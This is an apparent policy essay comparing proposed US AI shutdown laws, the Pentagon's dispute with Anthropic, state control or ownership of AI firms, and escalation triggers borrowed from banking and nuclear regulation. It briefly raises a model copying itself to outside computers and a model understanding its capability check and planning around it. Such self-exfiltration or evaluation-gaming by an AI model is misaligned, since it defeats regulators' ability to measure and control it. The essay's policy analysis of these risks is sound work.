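Suppose a very large developer's public model can break into the control systems of a regional power grid. On day 0 an independent verifier tells the Commerce Department that criminals could use the model to cause several billion dollars of damage within weeks. Nobody has suffered harm yet, and the model has not hidden anything or resisted control.

Under the FRONTIER Act, the Secretary of Commerce can suspend the model that day. The developer asks for a hearing on day 2, and on day 12 it finishes a new safeguard and asks the Secretary to lift the order. If the safeguard meets the stated criteria, the model should be available again by day 26. If the Secretary rejects the safeguard and issues a final order on day 32, the developer can sue.

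Under the AI Kill Switch Act, no one can issue an order on day 0, because no covered incident has occurred. Suppose the developer keeps the model online, and on day 20 criminals use it for an attack that causes $150 million in damage. That exceeds the bill's $100 million threshold for damage the developer did not intend, so Homeland Security can now issue an order.

| Day | FRONTIER Act | AI Kill Switch Act | Anthropic's draft |
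|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Commerce can suspend the model | No order is possible | Commerce can ask a judge to suspend the model |
| 2 | Developer asks for a hearing | No order is possible | The judge may have ruled, or may want more evidence |
| 12 | Developer asks Commerce to lift the order | No order is possible | Developer can show the judge its new safeguard |
| 20 | Model is still suspended, unless Commerce has lifted the order | Attack occurs; Homeland Security can order a shutdown | Depends on the judge |
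| 22 | No new deadline | Last day to petition for reconsideration | Depends on the judge |
| 26 | Answer to the day 12 request is due | Petition is pending | Depends on the judge |
| 27 | Hearing decision is pending | Answer is due; silence means refusal | Depends on the judge |
| 32 | Hearing decision is due; a final order can follow, and the developer can then sue | Order continues | Depends on the judge |
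| 80 | Final order continues | Last day to go to the appeals court | Depends on the judge |
| 122 | Final order of day 32 ends, unless renewed | Order still has no end date | Depends on the judge |

A suspension under the FRONTIER Act can last at most 135 days without a renewal, which happens if the Secretary issues the final order on day 45. But the bill does not require the Secretary to issue any order, even after a verifier's referral. Requiring the Secretary to decide in writing within a few days, whether or not the decision is to issue an order, would make an awkward warning harder to ignore.

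### The price of defiance

If the developer ignored an order for 18 days, as long as the June restrictions lasted, one continuing violation could cost it up to $180 million under the FRONTIER Act, which allows fines of up to $10 million a day for each violation. The AI Kill Switch Act allows up to $20 million a day, or $360 million over the same period, after notice and an opportunity for a hearing.

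A company with $30 billion in annual revenue, for example, earns about $82 million a day, or nearly $1.5 billion in 18 days. The two maximum fines would equal about 12 percent and 24 percent of that revenue. If the suspended model brought in more than about an eighth of the company's revenue, the daily revenue from keeping it online would exceed the FRONTIER Act's fine.

Fines alone are therefore a weak deterrent for the largest companies. The FRONTIER Act adds prison terms of up to 10 years for people who wilfully violate an order or direct others to do so. It also makes injunctions easier for the government to get, and a company that defied one would be in contempt of court. Few executives would risk prison for three weeks of sales. The AI Kill Switch Act has a larger fine but no criminal penalty of its own, so it may well deter less.

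### Fifty deaths or a billion dollars

The FRONTIER Act and Anthropic's draft use much the same severity threshold as California's SB 53: death or serious injury for more than 50 people, or more than $1 billion in damage. Officials could act before any harm occurred, because the threshold covers threatened harm. The News International's *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block?* reports that observers still consider this a high standard, and points out that the draft comes from a company the law would regulate.

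There are good reasons for a high threshold. A suspension can cost a developer hundreds of millions of dollars and cut off customers who have done nothing wrong. A low threshold would let officials justify suspending almost any model. Courts, police and ordinary regulators can deal with smaller harms, such as a $20 million hack, after they happen.

The threshold also excludes some large harms because the damage must come from a single incident. If criminals used a model for a thousand unrelated thefts of $5 million each, the victims would lose $5 billion, but the Secretary might have no power to intervene because each theft would fall far below $1 billion. Business Today notes that none of the recent incidents involving AI agents caused mass casualties or billions of dollars in damage. They could still be evidence that worse incidents are coming, but officials would have to prove the connection.

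The threshold also does not specify how likely the harm must be. A 1 percent chance of killing 10,000 people means 100 expected deaths, but the Secretary could act on it only if 1 percent counts as a "material" risk, and the FRONTIER Act does not specify whether it does. An accident that would kill 40 people and injure nobody else falls below the threshold even if it is nearly certain.

The FRONTIER Act applies the same threshold to every measure, which seems a mistake. The Secretary needs a finding of mass harm to block one dangerous use for a week, just as for a complete shutdown. The AI Kill Switch Act comes closer to matching the response to the danger. Its threshold for unintended harm is 10 deaths or $100 million, and the remedy can be as mild as slowing the system down. Congress could keep the higher threshold for full suspensions and allow short, narrow restrictions at a lower one.

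### The European Commission's powers

European Union law already lets officials take a model off the market. Articles 91 to 93 of the AI Act let the European Commission demand information from the provider of a general-purpose model and evaluate the model, with help from outside experts if needed. The Commission can then tell the provider to meet its legal duties or reduce a systemic risk. It can also tell the provider to restrict the model's availability, withdraw it or recall it.

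A provider that refuses to supply information, give access or carry out a required measure faces the same maximum fine as one that fails to report an incident. The maximum is 3 percent of worldwide turnover, or $900 million for a company with a turnover of $30 billion. That is five times the FRONTIER Act's maximum for one 18-day violation.

These enforcement powers began only on 2 August 2026, and they suit a slower process than emergency action. The Commission can require new safeguards against a systemic risk only after an evaluation raises serious and substantiated concern. It may first hold a "structured dialogue", in which the provider can offer commitments that the Commission then makes binding. The Act does not expressly require such an evaluation before the Commission restricts or recalls a model, so the Commission could perhaps move faster if necessary. But the Act sets no timetable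 for that decision and no date on which a restriction would lapse.

### What an order cannot undo

An order works best on a model that runs only on computers its developer controls. The FRONTIER Act's orders bind the developer, its affiliates and successors, and people who knowingly act with them, but not unrelated people who have already downloaded published weights. The Secretary could forbid publication in advance, which may be the most valuable use of the power for open-weight models. The AI Kill Switch Act does not cover a company that only publishes weights, since it applies to companies that provide access through a hosted service or something similar.

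Under the FRONTIER Act, a suspension order automatically covers modified versions of the model and later models trained largely on its outputs, unless the Secretary decides otherwise. A developer therefore could not put a slightly fine-tuned version back on sale under a new name. But a foreign laboratory that had already trained its own model on the suspended model's outputs could keep using that model.

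Stolen weights are worse, because suspending the original may help the thief. If a criminal group has a copy of a model that is good at hacking, the people defending hospitals and power grids may need the same model to find weaknesses in those systems first. A sensible order would keep the model available to vetted defenders, and the FRONTIER Act allows that kind of partial restriction. A model that had copied itself to outside computers would pose a similar problem, because the copies could keep running even if the developer obeyed the order.

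Suspension also harms the services that depend on a model. Suppose a hospital uses an AI agent to move patient records to a new system, and an order stops the agent halfway through. Some records might be in the old system, some in the new one and some in neither. The AI Kill Switch Act deals with this better than the FRONTIER Act. It directs regulators to consider the risk to critical infrastructure and the use of backups or earlier versions, and requires the company to notify users of an order as far as practicable. The FRONTIER Act does require a timeline for compliance, so the Secretary could give the hospital a few hours to finish the transfer. If the danger were too urgent to allow that delay, the hospital would need a backup that did not use the suspended model.

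## Directing a company without owning it

An emergency order makes a developer stop something. Under directed control, the state also decides what the company must do, whom it may deal with or who runs it, while private owners keep their shares. Officials can reach that point gradually. They can set harsh terms as a customer, make the company serve the government first, veto its decisions, or install a manager.

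### The Pentagon's terms for Anthropic

A government that rejects a supplier's terms can buy elsewhere, as any customer can, but it may also be able to drive away the supplier's other customers. The Pentagon tried to do this to Anthropic in 2026.

US defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude, Anthropic's AI model, since 2024. The terms for military users allowed offensive cyber operations but prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, according to the *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) by the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California. These limits existed only in the contract. Anthropic could not see what the military asked Claude, and it could not alter or switch off a model that the Pentagon had installed.

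In autumn 2025 the Pentagon demanded the right to use Claude for "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept those on lethal autonomous warfare, for which it considered Claude too unreliable, and on surveillance, where it argued that existing law was not written for what AI makes possible. On 24 February 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Dario Amodei three days to accept. If Amodei refused, Hegseth would either label Anthropic a "supply chain risk", treating it as a danger to national security, or treat it as essential and use the Defense Production Act to make it serve the military without the restrictions.

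Anthropic refused. On 27 February President Trump told every federal agency to stop using its products. Hegseth then announced that no company doing business with the military could have any commercial dealings with Anthropic, even on unrelated work. Anthropic told the court that these measures could cost it several billion dollars in 2026 revenue, and no one disputed this.

In early March the Pentagon made the supply chain risk label official under two statutes. The statutes define that risk differently, and challenges under each go to different courts, which reached opposite results.

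Section 3252 of the military procurement code covers the risk that an "adversary" may sabotage or subvert a national security system. On 27 August Judge Rita Lin of the California court ruled the Pentagon's designation under that law illegal. She accepted that the Pentagon could choose another supplier, but found that Hegseth had no power to order contractors to boycott the company. She also found that officials had violated the First Amendment by punishing the company for criticising them, and had given it no proper chance to respond beforehand. The officials' case relied entirely on a four-page memo by Emil Michael, the under secretary who had negotiated with Amodei. The day after Hegseth signed the designation, Michael emailed Amodei that they were "very close" to a deal.

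The Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 is broader because it covers the risk that "any person" may sabotage or otherwise manipulate a product, according to Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA*. On 25 September the federal appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold the Pentagon's exclusion of Claude under this Act. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) reports the majority's holding that the definition "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". Anthropic may not be able to access an installed model, but the Pentagon would need new versions, and Anthropic's training would shape each of them. Judge Karen Henderson dissented because she thought Congress had meant subversive and deceptive acts, not a contractor's open enforcement of its own terms.

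The majority's reading could cover almost any AI supplier, because every developer shapes its models through training. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) asks whether a logistics contractor that refused to send staff into a war zone without enough protection would also count as a risk. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, argues that the California court gave too little weight to the uncertainty created when a critical supplier reserves control over lawful military uses. That uncertainty is a good reason to keep Claude out of military systems, including those that contractors build, but it does not justify Hegseth's boycott of unrelated business.

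On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. The government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Full courts rarely agree to rehear cases, but Morse (2026, *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*) thinks the D.C. Circuit probably will, because it has reversed rulings for the executive in three major cases since 2018. For now, the exclusion under the 2018 Act remains in force, while a permanent injunction blocks the other designation (National Law Review, *D.C. Circuit Upholds Anthropic FASCSA Designation*). Contractors must remove Claude from military work if a Pentagon contracting officer tells them to in writing.

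The government has been inconsistent. Anthropic, which signed the White House Accord, met administration officials on 3 December, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). Two weeks earlier, Michael had said on television that the company was "definitely" still a supply chain risk. Freedom Bunker's *"Definitely" A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) quotes his complaint that Anthropic's terms rule out battlefield management and weapons development. Those limits are much wider than the two that the California court described.

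Exclusion has so far failed to direct Anthropic. The company kept its restrictions and sold shares to the public in November at a valuation of almost $2 trillion. The pressure may work better on its competitors. Henderson warned that whichever company replaces Anthropic will have to agree to the Pentagon's demands or risk the same label.

### Priority orders under the Defense Production Act

Hegseth's other threat, to use the Defense Production Act, was stronger because a company cannot refuse a valid order under it. The Act lets the president require a company to accept a contract he considers necessary for national defence, and to perform it before its other work. He can also allocate materials, services and facilities. The government pays for what it orders, and the Act protects the company from liability to customers whose orders it has to delay. The Pentagon routinely uses these priority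 orders for military equipment.

The Act would be simplest to apply to computing power. Suppose a cloud company has rented all of its 100,000 advanced chips to one AI laboratory, and the government places a priority order for 30,000 of them. The cloud company would have to free those chips, and the laboratory would need about 43 percent longer to finish the same training run. The government would not have taken any shares or told the laboratory what to train.

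It is less clear whether the Act could have made Anthropic drop its restrictions. Under the Commerce Department's regulations, a supplier may reject a priority order for something it does not supply, or if the buyer will not meet the supplier's regular terms of sale. Anthropic could have argued that it had never supplied the military with an unrestricted Claude. The Pentagon could have replied that it wanted the same model, and that limits on use are not the kind of terms the regulations protect. Anthropic would have had a stronger case if the order had required it to train a different model, because it could also have claimed that the government was forcing it to write code expressing values it rejected.

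The Act's power over contracts also excludes employment contracts, so the government can order a laboratory to do a job but cannot make its researchers stay to do it. This matters more for AI than for ammunition, because a few hundred people may have most of the relevant skills. The criminal fine for a wilful violation is at most $10,000, which is small for a frontier AI developer, although an executive could also go to prison for up to a year.

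### Vetoes over a company's decisions

A veto lets officials block particular decisions while leaving daily management to the company. The US government has one at U.S. Steel, through the golden share it received when Japan's Nippon Steel bought the company in 2025. The R Street Institute reports that the Trump administration used it to stop U.S. Steel from closing an unprofitable plant in Illinois. Because blocking a closure in effect orders the company to keep the plant running, a veto can also let officials direct what a company does.

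For a frontier developer, the most useful vetoes would probably cover new customers for dangerous models, the transfer of model weights and the removal of senior security staff. The state can block a decision only if it learns of it before the company acts, so it would need good reporting or someone inside the company.

In 2025 the Dutch government tried a broad veto over Nexperia, a Nijmegen chipmaker owned by China's Wingtech. On 30 September the economy minister, Vincent Karremans, issued an order under the Goods Availability Act, a 1952 law meant to keep essential goods available in an emergency. The ministry said he could now block or reverse decisions that might harm the company, its future in Europe or the supply of its chips. The order barred Nexperia for a year from moving assets, intellectual property or staff without permission, but normal production could continue.

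Nexperia's owner, Wingtech, kept its shares but soon lost most of the power that came with them. In a separate case, an Amsterdam court suspended Nexperia's Chinese chief executive, appointed an independent director with a deciding vote and put nearly all the shares under a custodian's management. The company's value still belonged to Wingtech.

China responded by blocking exports from Nexperia's Chinese plant, which packaged most of the company's chips, and carmakers in several countries began to run short of chips. Karremans suspended his order on 19 November, after 50 days and talks with the Chinese government, but the court's measures remained in force. The Dutch state never took any shares in Nexperia.

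The veto gave Karremans control over what happened in Nijmegen but not in China. A government directing an AI company could similarly lack control over foreign data centres, foreign staff and copies of a model the company had already sent abroad. It would do better to secure the weights before announcing the veto.

### Running a company for its owners

Britain went further than the Netherlands with British Steel. In spring 2025 the company's Chinese owner, Jingye, was preparing to close the two blast furnaces at Scunthorpe, which it said were losing about £700,000 a day. A blast furnace that cools down can be very difficult to restart, so the government could not wait until after a closure to intervene. It recalled Parliament on Saturday 12 April, and the Steel Industry (Special Measures) Act became law the same day.

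The Act allows a minister to order a steel company to keep equipment in use if the equipment is at risk of being shut down and the public interest requires its continued use. If the company does not comply, officials can enter the site, by force if necessary, and take the required steps themselves. A person who disobeys an order without a reasonable excuse can go to prison for up to two years. Jingye kept its shares but could no longer make the decision it cared about most, whether to keep operating at a loss.

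The Act has no expiry date. At the end of 2025 Jingye still owned British Steel, but the government was directing it and had spent more than £200 million on keeping it open. Jonathan Reynolds, then the business secretary, had told Parliament on the first day that public ownership was the likely next step. A government that already makes the decisions and pays for the losses gains little by leaving the shares with another owner.

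Germany made a federal regulator the trustee of Gazprom Germania, a gas company with a Russian owner, in April 2022 and nationalised the company in November. Nexperia, by contrast, covered its own costs, so the Dutch government did not have to fund it. A government would likewise not have to fund a profitable AI laboratory, but one that ran out of money would need public funding, as British Steel did.

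The United States has no general law for putting a government manager into a private company, except in special cases such as failing banks. The closest routine arrangement applies to defence contractors with foreign owners. To keep its security clearance, such a company may have to transfer the owner's voting rights to government-approved American citizens, while the owner keeps the profits. Congress could adapt this arrangement for frontier developers that do classified work, including those with American owners.

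A government manager would be better at preserving an AI company than at advancing it. The manager could guard the weights, keep a model online for hospitals and stop a risky training run. But the next model depends on researchers, who, unlike a steel mill's furnaces, could leave the day the government took over.

### The steel seizure ruling and compensation

In April 1952, during the Korean War, President Truman ordered his commerce secretary to take over most of America's steel mills to prevent a strike. The companies' presidents were to keep running the mills on the government's instructions. In *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer*, the Supreme Court ruled 6–3 that Truman had no such power. No statute authorised the seizure, and Congress had considered and rejected a similar power in 1947. The government returned the mills, and the strike went ahead.

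The ruling restrains a president who acts alone, but Congress could still authorise a takeover. The Cairo Review notes that a draft bill by Senator Marsha Blackburn refers to "potential nationalization or other strategic measures" for superintelligent AI, which it interprets as early contingency planning. In an influential concurring opinion in the steel case, Justice Robert Jackson wrote that a president's power is weakest when he acts against the will of Congress. So if Congress passed a law listing the orders that officials may give an AI company, a president would find it harder to defend an order that was not on the list.

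Existing statutes provide little authority for a seizure. The original Defense Production Act let the president requisition property, but Congress allowed that part to lapse in 1953. The Military Selective Service Act still lets the president take possession of a company's plant if the company refuses certain defence orders. That power covers articles and materials for the armed forces, and the government would have to persuade a court that an AI model is one of them.

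Anthropic relied on the same principle in its California case and lost on that point. Judge Lin found that the company had not shown that the president clearly lacked authority to make agencies stop using its products. That directive concerned what the government buys, which is very different from running a steel mill.

Even when a statute authorizes the government to take private property, the Fifth Amendment requires it to pay "just compensation", usually the market price. A temporary takeover can count as a taking. In *United States v. Pewee Coal Co.* (1951), the Supreme Court made the government pay for losses from its wartime control of a mine, although the owner had kept title. The government usually owes nothing for milder orders, because courts let regulation reduce the value of a business considerably before they treat it as a taking. They consider the economic loss, what investors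 could reasonably expect, and the kind of interference.

Buying Anthropic at its November valuation would cost roughly what Congress appropriates in a year for all discretionary programmes, including defence. The government could lower that price with orders issued before the purchase. Courts ignore a fall in value that the planned purchase itself causes, but they would struggle to separate that fall from one caused by a lawful suspension the year before. A law that permits both suspension and purchase should therefore require the company to be valued as of a date before the first suspension.

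### Small stakes, golden shares and half the votes

Shares give the state income, influence or both, depending on their terms. According to Kalash, OpenAI has reportedly discussed giving the US government a 5 percent stake so that citizens would share in the gains from AI. Such a stake without voting rights falls well short of public ownership.

Under Senator Bernie Sanders's plan, a public fund would hold 50 percent of the company's shares and have as many board seats as the other owners together. The fund could not outvote the other shareholders if they all opposed it, but ordinary shareholders often don't vote. If only 80 percent of the privately held shares were voted, the fund would cast 50 of every 90 votes, or about 56 percent. The plan would therefore often give the state control of shareholder votes, though not of the evenly divided board.

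The table compares these arrangements for an imaginary company worth $1 trillion. The last column shows how much value the state's holding would lose if a new safety rule cut the company's value by 10 percent.

| State's holding | What the state can do with it | Loss to the state from the rule |
|---|---|---|
| 5 percent, without votes | Receive dividends or sell | $5 billion |
| One golden share | Block the decisions named in its terms | Almost nothing |
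| 50 percent, with half the board | Block any board decision and win many shareholder votes | $50 billion |
| 100 percent | Decide everything | $100 billion |

By this comparison, a golden share is the best holding for safety because it gives the state a veto without giving it a financial reason to oppose its own rules. But it does not give the public a share of the profits. Sanders's plan would take the shares as a tax, which does not normally require compensation. The owners would surely argue that a tax on a few companies, payable in half their stock, is really a seizure, and it is hard to predict how a court would rule.

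### The case for going on to ownership

In *If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them* (2026), security expert Bruce Schneier and data scientist Nathan E. Sanders propose nationalising the two companies if investors give up on them. They point out that models are expensive to train and lose much of their value within months, while Chinese and open-source competitors give similar ones away. The companies could therefore fail even though millions of people rely on their products. Under their proposal, the government would turn the companies' research operations into national laboratories and have public bodies run the data centres like water or electricity utilities.

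This plan is sensible if an AI company goes bankrupt. Compensation would be cheap, and public ownership would keep the weights of powerful models from going to the highest bidder. But that has not happened, and investors valued Anthropic at almost $2 trillion three months after the essay appeared. Schneier and Sanders would also cut researchers' pay to civil service levels and let those who object leave. If other private laboratories were still hiring, the government might be left with outdated models and few of the people who could build new ones.

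Ackerman (2026), in *No Bailouts, Just Confiscations*, would use the Defense Production Act to take the companies without paying their owners or waiting for a market failure. He sees private control as a question of sovereignty, since some of the companies' employees think the technology could kill everyone. Outsiders cannot tell whether the companies are building an "extinction machine" or exaggerating to raise their share prices, and he thinks the public should not have to trust them in either case.

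Ackerman is right that it is strange to leave such a decision to private shareholders. However, his legal route seems unavailable, because the Act no longer gives the government power to requisition property and the Constitution requires compensation. Outside examiners with full access could address much of his complaint about secrecy, but not his objection to private power itself.

Some support for public control comes from inside the industry. Futurism quotes Sam Altman of OpenAI as saying it "might be better" if building human-level AI were a government project, though he thought this unlikely on the current path.

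### The case against ownership

The R Street Institute opposes all state ownership, including small stakes. It argues that officials would choose which companies and technical ideas deserve support, and that companies would compete for political favour instead of customers. Its best example is the Civil Aeronautics Board, which set American airline routes and fares until deregulation. The economist Alfred Kahn, who led the board in the late 1970s, concluded that the airlines had captured it so thoroughly that Congress should abolish it.

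The think tank also fears a loss of new ideas, since some of today's leading AI companies were unknown a few years ago and no official would have picked them. This argument is strong for the many companies that build products on top of AI models, but weaker at the frontier, where only a handful of companies can afford the largest training runs and competition is already limited. The Civil Aeronautics Board regulated private airlines and did not own them, so its record is at least as much evidence against badly designed licensing as against public ownership.

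The institute's warning about speech deserves more weight. A president who controlled an AI company could influence what millions of people read about him, which he could not do by controlling a steel mill. Directed control carries this danger too, so it needs the same exclusion of political content as licensing.

Ownership also creates a conflict of interest that regulation does not. In *Bernie Sanders' AI Sovereign Wealth Fund Plan Is Good* (Sanders and Schneier, 2026), the same two writers warned against the senator's fund. They expect a government that profits from AI companies to relax rules, suppress those companies' competitors and promote AI whether or not it is useful. They cite Norway's sovereign wealth fund, which owns large stakes in oil companies but has not steered them towards greener policies. This warning is consistent with their later essay because the senator's fund would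 hold shares beside private investors and gain when the price rose, whereas a public laboratory would have no share price to protect.

Kalash proposes firewalls to deal with the conflict. A separate fund would hold the shares, which would carry few or no votes, and the ministries that regulate AI companies or buy from them would have no part in managing it. The companies would get no exemption from competition or liability law and no promise of a rescue. These are good rules for a fund meant to share the profits. But the better they work, the less the government can use its shares to make a model safer, so a government that wants influence over safety would still need the regulatory powers it could have had without buying shares.

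## Choosing the triggers for moving up and down

A government with all these tools still has to decide when to use each one. In August 2026 the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation complained that the Trump administration was regularly preventing frontier releases "based on unspecified criteria". A government can instead set triggers in advance, which are events or measurements that permit or require it to move up or down a step.

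An important choice is whether a trigger permits a step or requires it. If it only permits escalation, officials can use their judgement, but they can also put off an unpleasant decision for years. American bank and nuclear regulators have long used triggers that require action.

### Four kinds of trigger

A broken rule, such as a late report or a false statement, is the easiest trigger to measure because the agency can usually prove it from documents. A company can avoid this trigger by writing a safety framework so vague that nobody can break it. A false alarm wastes some legal fees and management time. Missing a single violation also does little harm, but a company that gets away with several late reports will stop taking deadlines seriously.

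When the trigger is an incident, the developer usually sees it first and decides whether it counts. LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We’re Lucky* says that OpenAI did not report the RubyGems incident of May 2026, and has not said whether it told the EU's AI Office about a June breach of an Australian government health portal. LawAI thinks uncertainty about the scope of the reporting duty may be partly responsible. Agencies can rely less on the developer if they also take reports from victims, cloud companies and employees.

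A trigger that requires confirmed harm, like the one for stolen weights in the state laws, will often come too late. *When should an AI incident trigger an international response* points out that a developer whose weights are stolen is unlikely to see what the thief does with them. It also warns that triggers for single events can miss harms that emerge only from a pattern, such as large-scale manipulation, so a run of small incidents should count too. The main drawback of a false alarm is that companies report less if every report brings a penalty, whereas a missed incident can cause irreversible harm.

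The developer, an independent verifier or a government centre can measure a model's capabilities, but a developer can cheat by testing half-heartedly or by training the model to score just under the threshold. *Who Can Say No?* (2026) adds that a frontier model may itself understand the check and plan around it, a problem that other industries do not have. A false alarm keeps a useful product off the market for months. If a test misses a dangerous capability, the developer may release the model, which nobody can recall if the weights are public.

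The last kind of trigger is the failure of the lighter tool. A company might pay its fines and fix nothing, or an agency might receive accurate reports but have no power to act on them. The agency normally judges whether the tool has failed, but it may want to exaggerate the failure to gain a stronger power, or hide it because its own staff used the tool badly. An outside auditor such as the Government Accountability Office (GAO) should therefore review the agency's account. A company can game this trigger by repairing each fault just before the deadline and then letting it return. A false alarm gives the government a heavier power when more staff would have been enough, while a missed failure lets known problems continue for years.

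### Capital ratios and bank closures

Since 1991 Congress has required bank regulators to take Prompt Corrective Action (PCA) as a bank's capital falls. Capital is roughly what would be left for the owners if the bank sold its assets and paid its debts, so it absorbs losses before they reach depositors or the government fund that insures deposits. The figures below come from *Prompt Corrective Action* (2022), part of the enforcement manual of the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), which runs that fund.

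The first three ratios compare capital with the bank's assets, weighted by risk. Tier 1 is a stricter definition of capital than total capital, and common equity tier 1 is stricter still. The leverage ratio compares tier 1 capital with unweighted assets.

| Category | Total capital | Tier 1 | Common equity tier 1 | Leverage | What follows |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Well capitalised | 10% or more | 8% or more | 6.5% or more | 5% or more | Ordinary supervision |
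| Adequately capitalised | 8% or more | 6% or more | 4.5% or more | 4% or more | Limits on some kinds of deposit |
| Undercapitalised | Under 8% | Under 6% | Under 4.5% | Under 4% | No dividends, limited growth, and a plan to restore capital, generally within 45 days |
| Significantly undercapitalised | Under 6% | Under 4% | Under 3% | Under 3% | Limits on executives' pay, and at least one further measure, such as selling shares or replacing managers |
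| Critically undercapitalised | – | – | – | – | Receiver or conservator within 90 days, unless regulators justify another course |

A bank must meet all four ratios to stay in either of the top two categories. It falls into the lowest category if its tangible equity, a narrow measure of capital, is 2 percent of its total assets or less.

A receiver winds up a failed bank, while a conservator runs it for a time. A regulator that wants to do something other than appoint one of them must explain in writing why that would work better, get the FDIC's agreement, and make and justify the decision again after another 90 days. If the bank is still critically undercapitalised on average in the calendar quarter that begins 270 days after it entered that category, the regulator must appoint a receiver. A bank is exempt if it has positive net worth, is improving on several measures, and the heads of the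 regulator and the FDIC both certify that it is viable.

The FDIC can also move a bank down one category for unsafe practices, after notice and a chance for a hearing, but not into the lowest category. The Code of Federal Regulations (2023) lets the FDIC use its other powers before the ratios require action.

### Whether the bank triggers acted in time

The system looked successful in good years. GAO found that the number of undercapitalised banks and thrifts fell from 1,235 in 1992 to 14 in 2005, which it attributed partly to a strong economy.

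The financial crisis was a harder test of PCA, with more than 300 institutions failing between 2007 and mid-2011 at an estimated cost to the insurance fund of almost $60 billion. According to GAO's *Bank Regulation* (2011), every bank that went through PCA from 2008 and then failed caused the fund a loss. As a share of assets, these losses were similar to those at failed banks that had not gone through PCA. PCA therefore did not prevent widespread losses, but it may still have helped, since the comparison leaves out banks that recovered. *Fixing prompt corrective action* argues that the average loss rate was higher than before PCA. The severity of the crisis could explain much of that difference.

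GAO blames the choice of capital as the measure. Bad loans and poor management usually appear before capital falls, and by the time it does, a bank may be beyond saving. Measures of asset quality and liquidity (a bank's ability to pay out cash when depositors want it) helped predict which banks would fail. More than 80 percent of failed banks had been on a regulator's watch list, for more than a year on average, but regulators often took no enforcement action until a bank's last days.

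Silicon Valley Bank and Signature Bank failed in March 2023, at an estimated cost of $22.5 billion, according to GAO's *Bank Supervision* (2024). At the end of 2022, Silicon Valley Bank's holding company had a common equity ratio of 12 percent, nearly double the minimum for a well-capitalised bank, and Signature had 10 percent. Examiners had identified liquidity and management problems at both banks since 2018. The Federal Reserve began an informal enforcement action against Silicon Valley Bank in July 2022 and had not finished it when the bank failed eight months later. The FDIC took its first enforcement action against Signature the day before that bank failed.

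The Federal Reserve gave its examiners ten factors to consider before escalating, including the number of open concerns, but did not specify how many concerns warranted escalation. Another law already let regulators act on problems other than capital, such as poor management, but left them wide discretion over when to do so. In about six years, the FDIC used that law to escalate three times, and the Federal Reserve never did. This is fairly strong evidence that regulators will seldom use a trigger that permits action without requiring it.

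GAO wants Congress to add triggers for problems other than low capital. Bank regulators object that specific criteria would leave examiners little room to deal with new risks, and that the warning signs of one crisis may not predict the next. Both objections apply even more strongly to AI, which changes faster than banking. But a rule can set the minimum response and leave officials free to do more. GAO notes that Congress had not acted by February 2026, and that the Federal Reserve was still reviewing its procedures in August.

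### The nuclear Action Matrix

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) uses two sets of grades to place each nuclear plant in a column of its Action Matrix. Inspectors grade each problem at a reactor as Green (very low safety significance), White (low), Yellow (moderate) or Red (high), and plants report performance indicators every quarter on a similar scale. The current matrix is in the NRC's *Operating Reactor Assessment Program*, issued in May 2026.

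| Column | What puts a plant there | What the NRC does |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | All Green, or White findings that the plant identified itself | Normal inspections |
| 2 | Other White results | An extra inspection of the causes and repairs |
| 3 | One Yellow | A broader inspection; the regional administrator or a deputy meets senior managers |
| 4 | Two or more Yellows, or one Red | A much deeper inspection, an improvement plan and a letter recording what the plant must do |
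| 5 | Unacceptable performance | A shutdown order |

The system it replaced rated plants about once every two years and put the worst on a watch list. That list required little except observation, according to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *Reactor Oversight Process*, and Dresden, a plant in Illinois, was on it for nearly eight of the system's last ten years.

The last column depends on judgement. The NRC must conclude that it lacks reasonable assurance that the operator can or will protect the public, and no set number of Yellow findings is enough to establish that. PCA instead puts its firmest deadline at the last stage. For AI, the nuclear arrangement of fixed triggers early and judgement at the end looks better, because bank regulators most often failed to act at the beginning, and an automatic shutdown based on an unreliable test would be hard to defend.

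In rare cases, officials can do more or less than the matrix requires, but they cannot change the plant's column. The NRC's executive director must approve each departure, and the agency publishes the reasons. An AI agency should copy this, because it lets officials deal with a result that makes no sense and creates a record that others can criticise.

The NRC recently loosened the criteria. *Recommendations for Revising the Reactor Oversight Process* (Gavrilas, 2025) proposed changes "for greater efficiency" in June 2025, and the Commission approved them the following January (Safford, 2026, *Staff Requirements*). White findings no longer count towards a plant's column if the plant identified the problem itself, although inspectors still check the repair. This is sensible because it gives operators less reason to avoid looking for faults. The other main change, that several White results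 can no longer add up to Column 3, is more doubtful because a run of small failures may be the best early sign of bad management.

### The number that AI lacks

A capital ratio works as a trigger because banks calculate it by common rules and can raise it by selling new shares or cutting risk. AI has no equivalent measure. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* cites METR's finding that the laboratories' safety policies share no threshold for what counts as a dangerous capability.

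Training compute is the closest thing to a common measure across developers, but making a model safer doesn't reduce the compute already used to train it. Compute is therefore useful for deciding which developers to monitor, but not for deciding when a developer has done enough to move down a stage.

Capability scores fit the purpose better, but they are less settled. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* points out that risk usually rises gradually, whereas a 50 percent threshold would put scores of 49 and 51 percent in different categories. Khan, writing for the Institute for Security and Technology (2026), found that OpenAI's proposed federal law gave far more detail on overriding state laws than on measurement methods or threshold definitions. The lack of an agreed number is somewhat less of a drawback because even an agreed number gave no warning of the failures of 2023. An AI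 agency could start with graded findings, as the NRC does, and add numerical thresholds as the tests improve.

### If-then commitments and tripwires

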